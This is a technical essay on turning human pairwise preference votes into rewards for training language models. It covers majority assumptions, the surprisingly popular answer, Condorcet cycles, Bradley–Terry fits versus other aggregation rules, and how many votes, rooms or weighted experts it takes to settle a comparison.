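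A weaker assumption would also allow a developer to recover the true ordering. Suppose the true ordering is A, B, C, and 70% of evaluators pick A over B, 70% pick B over C, but 55% wrongly pick C over A. The majority verdicts form a cycle, but a developer could still recover the true ordering by choosing the one that agrees with the most votes overall. With 100 votes on each comparison, A, B, C agrees with 70 + 70 + 45 = 185 votes, and no other ordering agrees with more than 155. This method only requires the true ordering to agree with the most votes, which it always does if the majority is right on every comparison and sometimes does if it isn't.

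The gain is limited, since the method corrects a wrong verdict only when the other verdicts outweigh it. If a liking for confident prose biases every comparison in the same direction, the wrong verdicts are consistent with one another, and the ordering that agrees with the most verdicts is an ordering by confidence. The per-comparison majority assumption lets us trust each majority verdict. No weaker assumption could do so, because a single wrong majority would make that unsafe.

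### The surprisingly popular answer

All of this concerns what a developer can learn from votes alone. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, also ask each person to predict how other people will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people assume it is Philadelphia because that city is large and famous. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, McCoy said that about 33% of a group of MIT students answered "no", while the group had predicted 23%. So "no" was ten points more popular than predicted, and "yes" was ten points less popular, at 67% against a predicted 77%. The rule correctly picks "no", although two thirds of the students said "yes".

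A model from McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, shows why this can work. Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and each person sees one piece of evidence. If "yes" is true, 80% of people see evidence for "yes". If "no" is true, 70% still do, perhaps because the misleading fact is so well known. Everybody knows these percentages. A person who sees evidence for "yes" gives it a probability of

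0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53

and votes for it. A person who sees evidence for "no" gives "no" a probability of 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6 and votes for that. If the truth is "no", 70% of the group votes "yes" and the majority is wrong.

Next, each person predicts the share of "yes" votes. They don't know whether it will be 80% or 70%, so they average the two, weighted by how likely they think each is. Those who vote "yes" predict about 75.3%, and those who vote "no" predict 74%. The actual share is 80%, above both predictions, if "yes" is true, and 70%, below both, if "no" is true. Comparing the actual share with the predictions therefore shows which answer is true.

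The predictions show how people would have voted if the truth had been different, which the votes alone don't. Asking people how confident they are wouldn't provide this information. McCoy and Prelec report a proof that, under their assumptions, even knowing every respondent's exact probabilities isn't enough to identify the right answer.

A developer could try the same thing with the bridge summaries. Sixty in 100 evaluators picked the polished one. If the evaluators had predicted, on average, that 75 in 100 would pick it, the plain summary would be the surprisingly popular choice. Such a prediction is plausible if the people who spotted the error also expected others to miss it.

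In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, according to MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. Nearly four fifths of the errors remained. Most of these tests used questions with settled answers. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* notes that researchers had rarely tried the rule on future events, and comparisons of AI outputs are even less like questions about state capitals.

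The rule assumes that people know what others think, instead of assuming that the majority is right. "In the majority of cases the expert knows what the non-expert will think," Prelec told Scientific American for *Hive Mind*. The economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out to MIT News that when people know nothing about each other and predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's answer. The rule can also do worse than a majority vote. If 20% of a group believes a false rumour and everyone expects the figure to be 10%, the rule picks the rumour.

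McCoy and Prelec describe their assumption about evidence as weaker than the usual one. It is weaker in one respect, because evidence for an answer has to be more common when that answer is true than when it is false, but needn't reach a majority. But their theory also requires people to start from the same prior probabilities, know how evidence spreads, and update their beliefs correctly. The per-comparison majority assumption requires none of this, so neither assumption is weaker overall.

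### Peer prediction

Peer prediction extends the idea from choosing an answer to judging the people who give answers. It scores them by how well their reports predict other people's reports, so nobody needs to know the truth. In the slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate it with a puzzle in which the solver must find how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, not the 3 that the ratio of the radii suggests, because going around the larger circle adds one more turn. The puzzle appeared in the SAT, an American college entrance test, in 1982, and the people who set it got it wrong.

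Suppose Alice answers 4 to a puzzle and predicts that Bob will answer 3. Bob does answer 3, and predicts that Alice will too. Someone who can't do the puzzle still has a reason to trust Alice, because she predicted Bob's answer and he failed to predict hers. The idea is that a better-informed person can reproduce a less-informed person's reasoning, but not the other way round.

This requires Alice and Bob to answer honestly, share prior beliefs, and reason correctly. Qiu and colleagues think developers would probably have to drop these requirements before using the method to supervise AI systems. Simply paying people to predict others well and to be hard to predict would backfire, because they could answer the puzzle at random and save their effort for the predictions.

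A more careful version adds a third person, Carol, and rewards Alice according to how much her answer helps Carol predict Bob's. This removes the incentive to answer at random, but if Alice knows something that nobody else knows, reporting it earns her nothing. All three could also collude on false answers that are easy to predict. Qiu and colleagues suggest larger and more varied groups, in which Alice can't be sure that she alone knows something and collusion is harder to arrange. They call this closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

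## How do majority verdicts define a reward?

A majority verdict picks one option out of two, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every option. To get from one to the other, suppose we could put every comparison to the whole population. A function r is then a valid reward if, for every pair of options a and b,

r(a) > r(b) exactly when more than half of the population would pick a over b

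This defines the reward by what people would answer if asked. Asking them only measures the reward, so even outputs that nobody has seen have one, just as a lake has a temperature at depths nobody has measured.

Better data can reduce errors in measuring what the majority prefers, but it can't fix errors in how the reward is defined. If a developer polls 30 people and the sample happens to split the wrong way, paying for more votes will correct the verdict. Better data can also improve a reward model that mispredicts people's picks, like the one that Stiennon and colleagues optimised too hard. But if 60% of the whole population would pick the polished bridge summary, which contains the error, the definition itself gives that summary the higher reward, however accurately the developer measures people's picks.

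Under the per-comparison majority assumption, the definition produces no such errors. Every majority verdict agrees with the true ordering, so together the verdicts reproduce that ordering and can't form a cycle.

The simplest way to turn that ordering into numbers is to reward each option with the number of others it beats. Among n options, the best gets n − 1 and the worst gets 0. When there are infinitely many options, as with possible texts, we can list them one by one and give each new one a number between those of its neighbours in the ordering, since there is always another number between any two. Any other function that keeps the order is equally valid, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are no better than 100, 3 and −7.

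### When there is no shared ordering

Now suppose that people disagree because they have different values. A third of them rank three options in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Each person is consistent and nobody is mistaken, but a valid reward would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

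Xiao, Shi and colleagues use this example in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) to show that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent every set of preferences. They also cite a result that, with only three evaluators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Large groups with some common ground should produce far fewer cycles. Cycles are rare in big elections, but in 2021 majorities of voters in one Minneapolis ward preferred Arab to Gordon, Gordon to Wonsley, and Wonsley to Arab.

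A single reward has to overrule at least one majority in a cycle. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose using several rewards instead. They choose the rewards and their weights so that, on each pair, the total weight of the rewards favouring each option matches the share of people who prefer it. In the cycle above, three rewards with a weight of one third each would reproduce every two-to-one split exactly. This seems a sensible way to handle differences in values, but it handles noise badly because it preserves people's mistakes along with their preferences. In the bridge example, rewards with 60% of the weight would favour the summary that contains the error.

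### Best, middle and worst

Even a correct ordering leaves something out. Take two rewards for the same three outcomes:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second reward | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the outcomes in the same order, so verdicts on sure outcomes cannot distinguish them. But the rewards differ on whether the middle outcome is better than a coin flip between the best and the worst. The coin flip is worth 0.5 on average, which is less than the middle outcome is worth under the first reward and more than it is worth under the second.

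Economists call the order of the outcomes ordinal information. Cardinal information also includes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, so only the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Majority verdicts on sure outcomes give only ordinal information.

This wouldn't matter if an AI system always produced its best output, which is the same under both rewards. But language models usually generate text partly at random. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, therefore treat a text-writing system as a lottery over texts. They point out that a system that wins more than half of the comparisons may still be worse if it sometimes fails catastrophically. Suppose one system writes slightly better summaries than another for 99 engineering reports in 100, but its summary of the hundredth leads a firm to send lorries onto an unsafe bridge.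 No sensible engineering firm would use that system, even though it wins 99% of the comparisons.

The usual training method also depends on the gaps. Like Stiennon and colleagues, developers subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting version. For the standard form of this penalty, the best compromise gives an output y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp( r(y) / λ )

where p₀ is the starting model's probability and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the three outcomes start out equally likely and λ is 0.5. After training on the first reward, the model produces the best outcome 51% of the time, the middle one 42% and the worst 7%. After training on the second, the figures are 77%, 13% and 10%.

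Tasks with several steps raise the same problem, because reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. An assistant might get the best outcome today and the worst tomorrow, or the middle outcome on both days. The first plan totals 1 under either reward. The second plan totals 1.8 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second, so which plan is better depends on the reward. A developer can avoid adding up rewards by asking people to compare whole plans, but three possible outcomes on each of ten days make 59,049 plans, and each takes longer to judge than a single outcome.

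### Asking about gambles

Majority verdicts on gambles can show how much better one outcome is than another. Given three outcomes, evaluators choose between getting the middle one for certain and a gamble that gives the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. They should take the gamble when p is close to 1 and refuse it when p is close to 0. If the majority switches at p = 0.9, the middle outcome is worth 0.9 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. A developer who starts at p = 0.5 and halves the remaining range after each verdict can locate the switch to within a thousandth in ten comparisons.

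The justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky summarise. If preferences over gambles satisfy four conditions, there is a cardinal reward whose average ranks every gamble. The preferences must cover every pair, contain no cycles, have a changeover point like the one above, and satisfy independence, which means that mixing the same third possibility into both gambles doesn't change which is better.

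The group must now be right about gambles too. Near the changeover the two choices are almost equally good, so evaluators may be right only slightly more often than wrong. People also handle probabilities badly. In a problem from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second problem is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. No cardinal reward fits both answers, so if the true ordering has a cardinal reward, a majority that gave both answers would be wrong at least once.

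Independence may not even hold for the true ordering. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of two chatbots that never write anything offensive, one better than the other. If each is mixed with a third system that does write offensive things, a company might find both mixtures equally unusable.

I find it much harder to believe that evaluators have a positive edge on gambles than on sure outcomes. Evaluators who didn't notice that a condition in the bridge summary was wrong would have to weigh a flat but accurate summary against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous one.

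Vote shares mostly reflect how easy a difference is to see, so they are a poor guide to its size, although the Bradley–Terry model uses them that way. Evaluators might agree almost unanimously about a spelling mistake but split over whether a bridge is safe.

When people want different things, vote shares also don't show how strongly they want them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe an assistant for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose reading about it makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by ten units each. The average user gains 1.2 units, but 80% vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with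 unlimited data.

### Four ways to turn votes into a choice

Ordinal information is at least enough to find the best option, if the method uses it correctly. Imagine three new summaries of the bridge report. A is the best, but it uses engineering terms that most evaluators can't follow, so it beats each of the others by only 51% to 49%. B is a good plain summary. C is B with an important sentence missing, and 99% of evaluators pick B over C. The true ordering is A, B, C, and the majority picks the better summary in every pair.

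Developers could turn these votes into a choice in at least four ways:

- **Majority labels.** Replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict, and score each option by its number of wins.
- **Average win rate.** Score each option by its average share of the votes against the others. Voting theorists call this the Borda count.
- **Bradley–Terry scores.** Fit scores to the individual votes in the usual way, with the same number of votes on each pair.
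- **A comparison game.** Let two players each name an option, ask a random evaluator to pick between them, and find the best strategy.

| | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wins | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Average win rate | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.25 | B |
| Bradley–Terry score | 0.78 | 1.47 | 0 | B |
| Probability of being named in the game | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |

Two of the four methods put the wrong summary first, even though a majority is right on every pair and the votes come from the whole population. B's average is high because B beats C by a wide margin, but that margin is irrelevant to whether B is better than A. A would come first if the developer removed C, and B's average would rise further if the developer added other damaged copies of B.

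The Bradley–Terry fit makes the same mistake for a reason we can work out. At the best fit, a small change to any score no longer reduces the total penalty. For each option a, this requires

Σ σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ (share who pick a over b), summed over the other options b

The left side is a's total win rate according to the model, and the right side is its actual total. Since the two are equal and an option with a higher score has a higher predicted total, the scores must rank the options by their actual totals. In this example, the fit predicts that A beats B 33% of the time, but the actual figure is 51%. It also predicts 69% for A over C and 81% for B over C. No Bradley–Terry scores could match all three actual shares. Because odds multiply in the model, 51% for A over B and 99% for B over C would require A to beat C more than 99% of the time.

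Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result assuming that the developer samples pairs uniformly, has unlimited data, allows any option to receive any score, and adds a small penalty on large scores. They also prove that the fitted reward can contradict the ranking by average benefit even when a majority agrees with that ranking on every pair.

The ranking depends on how many votes the developer collects on each pair, as well as on what people think. If the developer collects equal numbers of votes on A–C and B–C but more on A–B, B stays in first place until A–B has 24 times as many votes as either of the others. Beyond that, A comes first.

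The same applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, this method favours outputs with a high win rate against outputs of the starting model, but can fail to do so when developers collect more comparisons of some kinds of output, such as long or controversial ones, than of others.

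Win rates do give the right order under the stronger assumption, made by Sun and colleagues, that accuracy rises with the gap in quality. If A is truly better than B, then A does at least as well as B against every third option and beats B directly, so its win rate is higher. The example violates this assumption, because the gap between A and C is wider than the gap between B and C, but only 51% of evaluators compare A and C correctly. Such cases don't seem unusual to me, because people find it easy to compare two versions of the same text and hard to compare texts written for different readers.

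### The comparison game

In the game, each player wants to name the option that the evaluator will pick. If one player names A, the other wins only 49% of the time by naming B or C, so neither player can do better than naming A. Whenever a majority prefers one option to each of the others, naming that option is the best strategy, however small the margins.

The game also has a solution when the verdicts form a cycle. No single option is then safe to name, because the other player could name one that beats it. But each player can choose at random, with probabilities that guarantee at least an even chance of winning against any opponent. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) calls such a set of probabilities a von Neumann winner and shows that one always exists. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) notes that this is the same as a voting rule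 that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984 under the name maximal lotteries.

In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters preferred A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. The solution is to name A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. An opponent who always names A loses to C by seven votes and beats B by one, but B comes up seven times as often as C, so the losses and wins cancel out on average. The same happens for an opponent who always names B or C. Counting wins gives a three-way tie, because each option beats one other, whereas the average win rate puts C first with 25 votes in total, against 24 for B and 20 for A.

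*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the game to language models. A learned preference model predicts the chance that a person would prefer one output to another. The language model then trains against a blend of its current and starting versions. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the game has exactly one solution. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the motive for this approach is that scoring formulas such as Bradley–Terry rule out cycles that real preferences may contain.

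The per-comparison majority assumption rules out cycles, so this advantage disappears. The game still finds the best option, but it doesn't rank the rest. Against A, the good plain summary and the damaged copy both win 49% of the time, so a player who knows the opponent will name A has no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Which methods respect majorities

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of voting rules, call a method pairwise majority consistent if it reproduces the majority verdicts whenever they form an ordering. Under the per-comparison majority assumption, the verdicts always form the true ordering, so this is the property a developer needs. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit lacks it, as the three summaries show, even when the reward can give any score to any option.

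Real reward models calculate a score from features of the text, which limits the orderings they can express. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which three options have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features, can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, so it cannot express the other four of the six possible orderings.

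Micha and her co-authors prove that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry penalty, or any of a broad class of other convex penalties, can reverse a unanimous preference. This can happen even when everyone ranks all the options, every pair has the same number of votes, and a linear reward could express each person's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong value in the proof, which they say can be corrected. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit never reverses a unanimous preference when everyone ranks all the options and every pair has the same number of votes.

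Hollender and Kraiczy explain how a fitted reward can get a unanimous preference wrong. Disagreement between voters limits the size of the weights, so fitting some comparisons better can mean fitting others worse. Common comparisons and those whose options have very different features have the most influence on the fit. It may therefore rank two similar options the wrong way round, even though everybody agrees about them.

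Micha and her co-authors prove that a linear reward fitted to majority labels reproduces the majority ordering whenever some linear reward can express it. If none can, the fitted reward must contradict some of the majority verdicts. They also prove that every linear method that uses only majority verdicts will sometimes contradict a unanimous one, because the labels don't distinguish a 51% majority from a 100% majority. They therefore design a method that first enforces every unanimous preference. It then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the options that a linear reward can still place there and chooses the one with the most majority wins.

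A more flexible reward doesn't remove the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, Hollender and Kraiczy construct options and three voters for which the usual fit reverses both a unanimous preference and a majority ordering. They extend the result about unanimous preferences to small neural networks with one hidden layer. These are worst cases, built to make a model of a known size fail, so they don't show how often a large reward model makes such mistakes. For linear rewards and comparisons spread evenly in every direction of the feature space, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fit respects unanimous preferences under some further conditions, but it can still violate majority orderings.

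Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each option's score depart from the linear formula and look for the smallest departures that satisfy the unanimous and majority preferences. Nobody can calculate a departure for a new text, so only the linear part can be used to score it. On a dataset of real preferences, the linear part alone still violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

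Xiao and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion for rewards that can give any score to any option. If people have ranked all the options, a Bradley–Terry fit to majority labels ranks the options by their number of majority wins, so it is pairwise majority consistent and respects unanimous preferences. As before, the fit ranks options by win rate, and once we round every majority up to 100%, the win rates of the three summaries become 1, 0.5 and 0.

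Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary practice already comes close to this, because developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. If every pair has exactly one label and the labels form an ordering, the usual fit reproduces that ordering. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well despite the negative theorems.

The theorem is sound, but here the "majority" for each pair is one person's answer. When disagreement is noise, that answer may well differ from the population's verdict. If one random evaluator judges each pair of the three summaries, A beats both others with probability 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%, and B beats both with probability 0.49 × 0.99, or 49%. In most of the remaining cases the three labels form a cycle, and the fit gives all the summaries the same score. A reward model that saw many similar trios would presumably average their labels, which recovers the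 win rates and puts B first again. The developer can reliably put A first only by asking enough people about each pair to tell 51% from 49%.

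## How many votes settle one comparison?

Telling a 51% majority from a 49% minority takes a lot of votes. Suppose a developer draws n evaluators at random and asks each one separately, so that every vote is right with probability 1/2 + γ. The majority can be wrong only if the share of right votes falls at least γ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from what we expect, limits the chance of this:

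P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2nγ²)

A developer who accepts an error probability of δ can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)

da Silveira and Smid (2020), in *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin*, use the same formula to decide which way a coin is biased. For δ = 0.01 it gives the third column below. The last column uses the normal approximation, which is less cautious.

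| Edge γ | Share who are right | Votes that guarantee 1% error | Votes needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 230 | 130 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 23,000 | 13,500 |
| 0.001 | 50.1% | 2.3 million | 1.35 million |

An edge ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many votes. Raising confidence adds fewer votes by comparison, since cutting the chance of error from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles the number guaranteed to be enough. At 23,000 votes a pair, the 64,832 judgements that Stiennon and colleagues published would settle two pairs split 51–49.

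### Why no method needs far fewer

After n votes, the better option leads by 2γn on average, while chance moves the lead by about √n in either direction. The lead stands out from chance only once 2γn exceeds √n, which takes more than 1/(4γ²) votes.

A cleverer method than counting doesn't help much. Suppose a share 1/2 + γ of one population picks summary A, and a share 1/2 − γ of another does. A method that is right 99% of the time must answer "A" with probability at least 0.99 in the first population and at most 0.01 in the second. But the probability of any event based on n votes differs between the two populations by at most about 2γ√n. This difference must be at least 0.98, so n must be at least about 0.24/γ², or 2,400 votes when γ is 0.01. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a proof of this kind for telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one. da Silveira and Smid cite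 stronger results showing that the factor ln(1/δ) is also unavoidable, even when the decision to stop collecting votes can depend on the votes so far.

### Without an edge floor

If a developer knows that the edge is at least 0.05 on every comparison, about 920 votes are enough to settle any of them. The per-comparison majority assumption only requires each edge to be positive, however small, so no fixed number of votes is enough for every comparison. For example, with a million votes and an edge of 0.00001, the majority is right only about 51% of the time.

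The developer can instead keep collecting votes until one option has a clear lead. This saves votes even when the edge is known. At an edge of 0.01, a developer who stops as soon as either option leads by 115 votes picks the wrong one less than 1% of the time and needs about 5,600 votes on average, compared with 13,500 for a poll of fixed size. But the lead needed for a given error rate depends on the edge, which the developer usually doesn't know.

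da Silveira and Smid handle an unknown edge by guessing a large one and halving the guess after each inconclusive round. For δ = 0.01 their procedure starts like this:

| Round | Guessed edge | New votes | Share an option needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 11 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 52 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 234 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1,009 | 56.25% |

Each round is another chance to make a mistake, so the procedure gives round i an error allowance proportional to 1/i², and the allowances add up to δ. If 60% of the population is right, the procedure usually stops in round 4, after 1,306 votes, nearly six times the 230 that would be enough if the developer knew the edge. Part of the excess arises because each round ignores the votes from earlier ones. Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues (2013), in *lil' UCB*, call this kind of doubling wasteful and avoid it in their method for finding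 the best of several options.

Some of the excess would remain under any design. The expected cost of the halving procedure is of order

( ln ln(1/γ) + ln(1/δ) ) / γ²

and da Silveira and Smid left it as an open problem whether a better procedure could drop the first term. Farrell (1964), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Expected Sample Size in Certain One Sided Tests*, had in effect already shown that none can, if its error probability is to stay below δ at every edge. Jamieson and colleagues explain why with the law of the iterated logarithm. When a population is split evenly, chance alone keeps producing leads of about √(2n ln ln n) as votes come in. A rule that stops at smaller leads will sooner or later stop on one of these, and if the true edge is tiny it then picks the wrong option almost half the time. A real lead of 2γn outgrows the chance leads only at about

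n = ln ln(1/(4γ²)) / (2γ²)

The double logarithm grows slowly as the edge shrinks, from 1.2 at an edge of 0.1 to 2.5 at 0.001 and 3.3 at 0.000001. Not knowing the edge therefore raises the number of votes needed much less than the edge's being small does. The extra term doesn't apply at every small edge, since a method can be tuned to do well at particular ones. But Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) show in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that it applies at nearly all the edges in certain sequences shrinking to zero, and for many kinds of data besides yes-or-no votes.

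A rule that collects votes until one side has a clear lead also needs a limit on the number of votes. Farrell's theorem implies that if the population is exactly tied, a test with a 1% error probability on each side has at least a 98% chance of never stopping. The majority assumption excludes ties, but a developer can't recognise one in advance. A limit of 1,000 votes guarantees an error probability of at most 1% for edges down to about 0.048. For smaller edges, the test may have to end without a verdict.

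In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) build such a refusal into a procedure that has a language model answer the same question several times and takes the majority answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, it used 22.3% fewer answers than a fixed eight per question, but it declined to answer 18.8% of the questions. The version they tested relies on calibration, not on their theorems. They also stress that their guarantees concern the majority answer, which may be wrong. For human evaluators, the majority assumption has to supply the link between the majority answer and the correct one.

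### Polling everyone

In a finite population, settling a comparison never requires more votes than there are people. Suppose the population has 1,001 members, 501 of whom pick the better summary. The formula gives 9.2 million votes because it assumes that the same person can be drawn more than once. Asking everyone once takes 1,001 votes and identifies the majority with certainty.

Election auditors work this way in risk-limiting audits. According to the Carter Center, they check a random sample of paper ballots and stop if the evidence for the reported winner is strong. Otherwise they draw more ballots, continuing to a full hand count if necessary.

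Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, work out when to stop collecting votes that arrive one at a time before a deadline. The lead required to stop first rises with the number of votes cast, then falls once too few voters remain to overturn it. They tested a simplified version of the rule on past referenda of Polkadot, a blockchain whose token holders vote on spending. With an error tolerance of 2%, it would have decided the median referendum on day 11 of 28, and it disagreed with the outcome at the deadline in fewer than 2% of cases. They assume that when people vote is unrelated to how they vote. This may not hold for a developer who collects answers online, because the fastest evaluators may also be the least careful.

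Polling every evaluator settles a comparison only if each person has a fixed answer. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, many evaluators changed their minds within three days. When answers change like this, even a complete poll is only a sample of the answers the same people might have given.

### A group in one room

So far every evaluator has judged alone. A developer might instead gather people in a room, have someone brief them on the bridge report, and let them talk before they vote. They all hear the same briefing and conversation, so if something they hear misleads one of them, it probably misleads others. Over all the rooms the developer might have convened, votes within a room are therefore correlated.

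If the correlation between any two members' being right is ρ, the share of right votes varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With ρ = 0.01, a room of 100 is worth about 50 separate voters, a room of 1,000 about 91, and no room is worth more than 100. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this formula for teams of AI agents and puts the result into a normal approximation to estimate how often the majority is right. For a room of unlimited size at this correlation, the estimate is 98% at an edge of 0.1 and 58% at an edge of 0.01.

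These figures are only a heuristic, because they account for how much the share of right votes varies but not for the pattern of variation. In a common model of dependence, some voters follow an opinion leader. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates such models into correlations. In a simple case, the leader is as accurate as everyone else, and each voter copies the leader with probability 0.1 and otherwise votes independently. Two voters both copy the leader with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the correlation between their votes is 0.01.

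If members are right 60% of the time, then even when the leader is wrong, 0.9 × 60% = 54% of a large group votes correctly and the majority is practically always right, so the heuristic was too pessimistic. It is too optimistic when members are right 51% of the time. Only 46% of the group then votes correctly when the leader is wrong, so the leader decides the outcome and the group is right 51% of the time, regardless of its size. In this model, one person with a 10% following decides every comparison with an edge below about 0.056.

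Adding people to a room doesn't help when they all follow the same leader. The developer needs more rooms, each with its own leader, and the formula for n now gives the number of rooms. The same is true when a group agrees on a single verdict, as a jury does. Twelve people who deliberate together supply one vote, so repeating the measurement requires twelve new people. If such groups are right 60% of the time, reducing the error to 1% takes 230 groups, or 2,760 people.

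Discussion may raise accuracy enough to make up for this. Settling a comparison with meetings of m people takes fewer people in total than separate votes if the group's edge is more than √m times the individual edge. For twelve people the factor is about 3.5. If individuals are right 60% of the time, groups would have to be right about 85% of the time, which would be hard to achieve. If individuals are right 51% of the time, groups need to be right only 53.5% of the time. So discussion is most likely to reduce the number of people needed on hard comparisons, which require the most separate votes, though a meeting takes more of each person's time than a vote does.

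Discussion can also turn a negative edge positive, which adding more separate votes can't do. Only 40% of evaluators picked the accurate bridge summary, but 99.8% of random groups of twelve would include at least one person who did. If that person had noticed the false condition and could point to the sentence in the report, nearly every group would reach the right verdict. If each group instead followed its initial majority and tossed a coin for ties, about 25% would. A developer can't assume that discussion will correct the majority, so they need separate evidence of the edge that groups have after meeting.

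### Giving better evaluators more weight

A simple majority ignores differences in skill between evaluators, but those differences can still make the majority more accurate. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes Hoeffding's theorem about juries with a given average accuracy. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority 78% of the time, while two infallible jurors and one who is right 10% of the time have the same average accuracy but always reach the right majority.

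A developer who knows each evaluator's accuracy can do better by weighting the votes. Suppose a structural engineer is right 90% of the time and a member of the public 60%. If the two options start out equally likely to be the better one, the engineer's vote multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen option by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the other person's vote multiplies them by 1.5. Independent votes multiply together, so their logarithms add, and the best rule gives each evaluator the weight

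w = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is that person's accuracy. The engineer gets 2.20 and the member of the public 0.41. Five members of the public can't outvote the engineer, but six can.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule for expert panels in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, work out how reliable it is. They define a panel's potential as

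Φ = Σ (p − 1/2) · ln( p / (1 − p) ), summed over its members

and prove that the weighted vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−Φ/2). When every member has the same small edge γ, Φ is about 4nγ², and the bound becomes Hoeffding's again.

Weighting votes reduces the number needed when members differ in accuracy. Suppose one person in ten is an engineer who is right 90% of the time, and everyone else is right 51% of the time. A randomly chosen member is then right 54.9% of the time, so a simple majority needs about 960 votes to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%. With weighted votes, 110 are enough if 11 of them come from engineers. A simple majority of the same 110 people would be right about 86% of the time.

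In this example, the 11 engineers contribute a total of 9.67 to the potential, and the other 99 people contribute a total of 0.04. The developer could therefore poll only the engineers, but the verdict would then depend on an assumption about a few specialists rather than one about a large group.

It also depends on knowing who is accurate. Evaluators can be tested on comparisons with known answers, such as ones with planted errors, but the 1/γ² law also applies to the number of test questions needed. Distinguishing an evaluator who is right 51% of the time from one who is right 49% of the time could take 23,000 questions. Identifying a 90% evaluator takes far fewer, so testing is better for finding experts than for ranking everyone else.

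Short tests produce unreliable weights. An evaluator who answers all ten test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich suggest using the estimated edge itself as the weight. This works with as little as one test question per person, but the guarantee is much weaker. If every evaluator is right 60% of the time, guaranteeing at most 1% error takes about 5,800 votes with this method and 230 with an unweighted majority vote.

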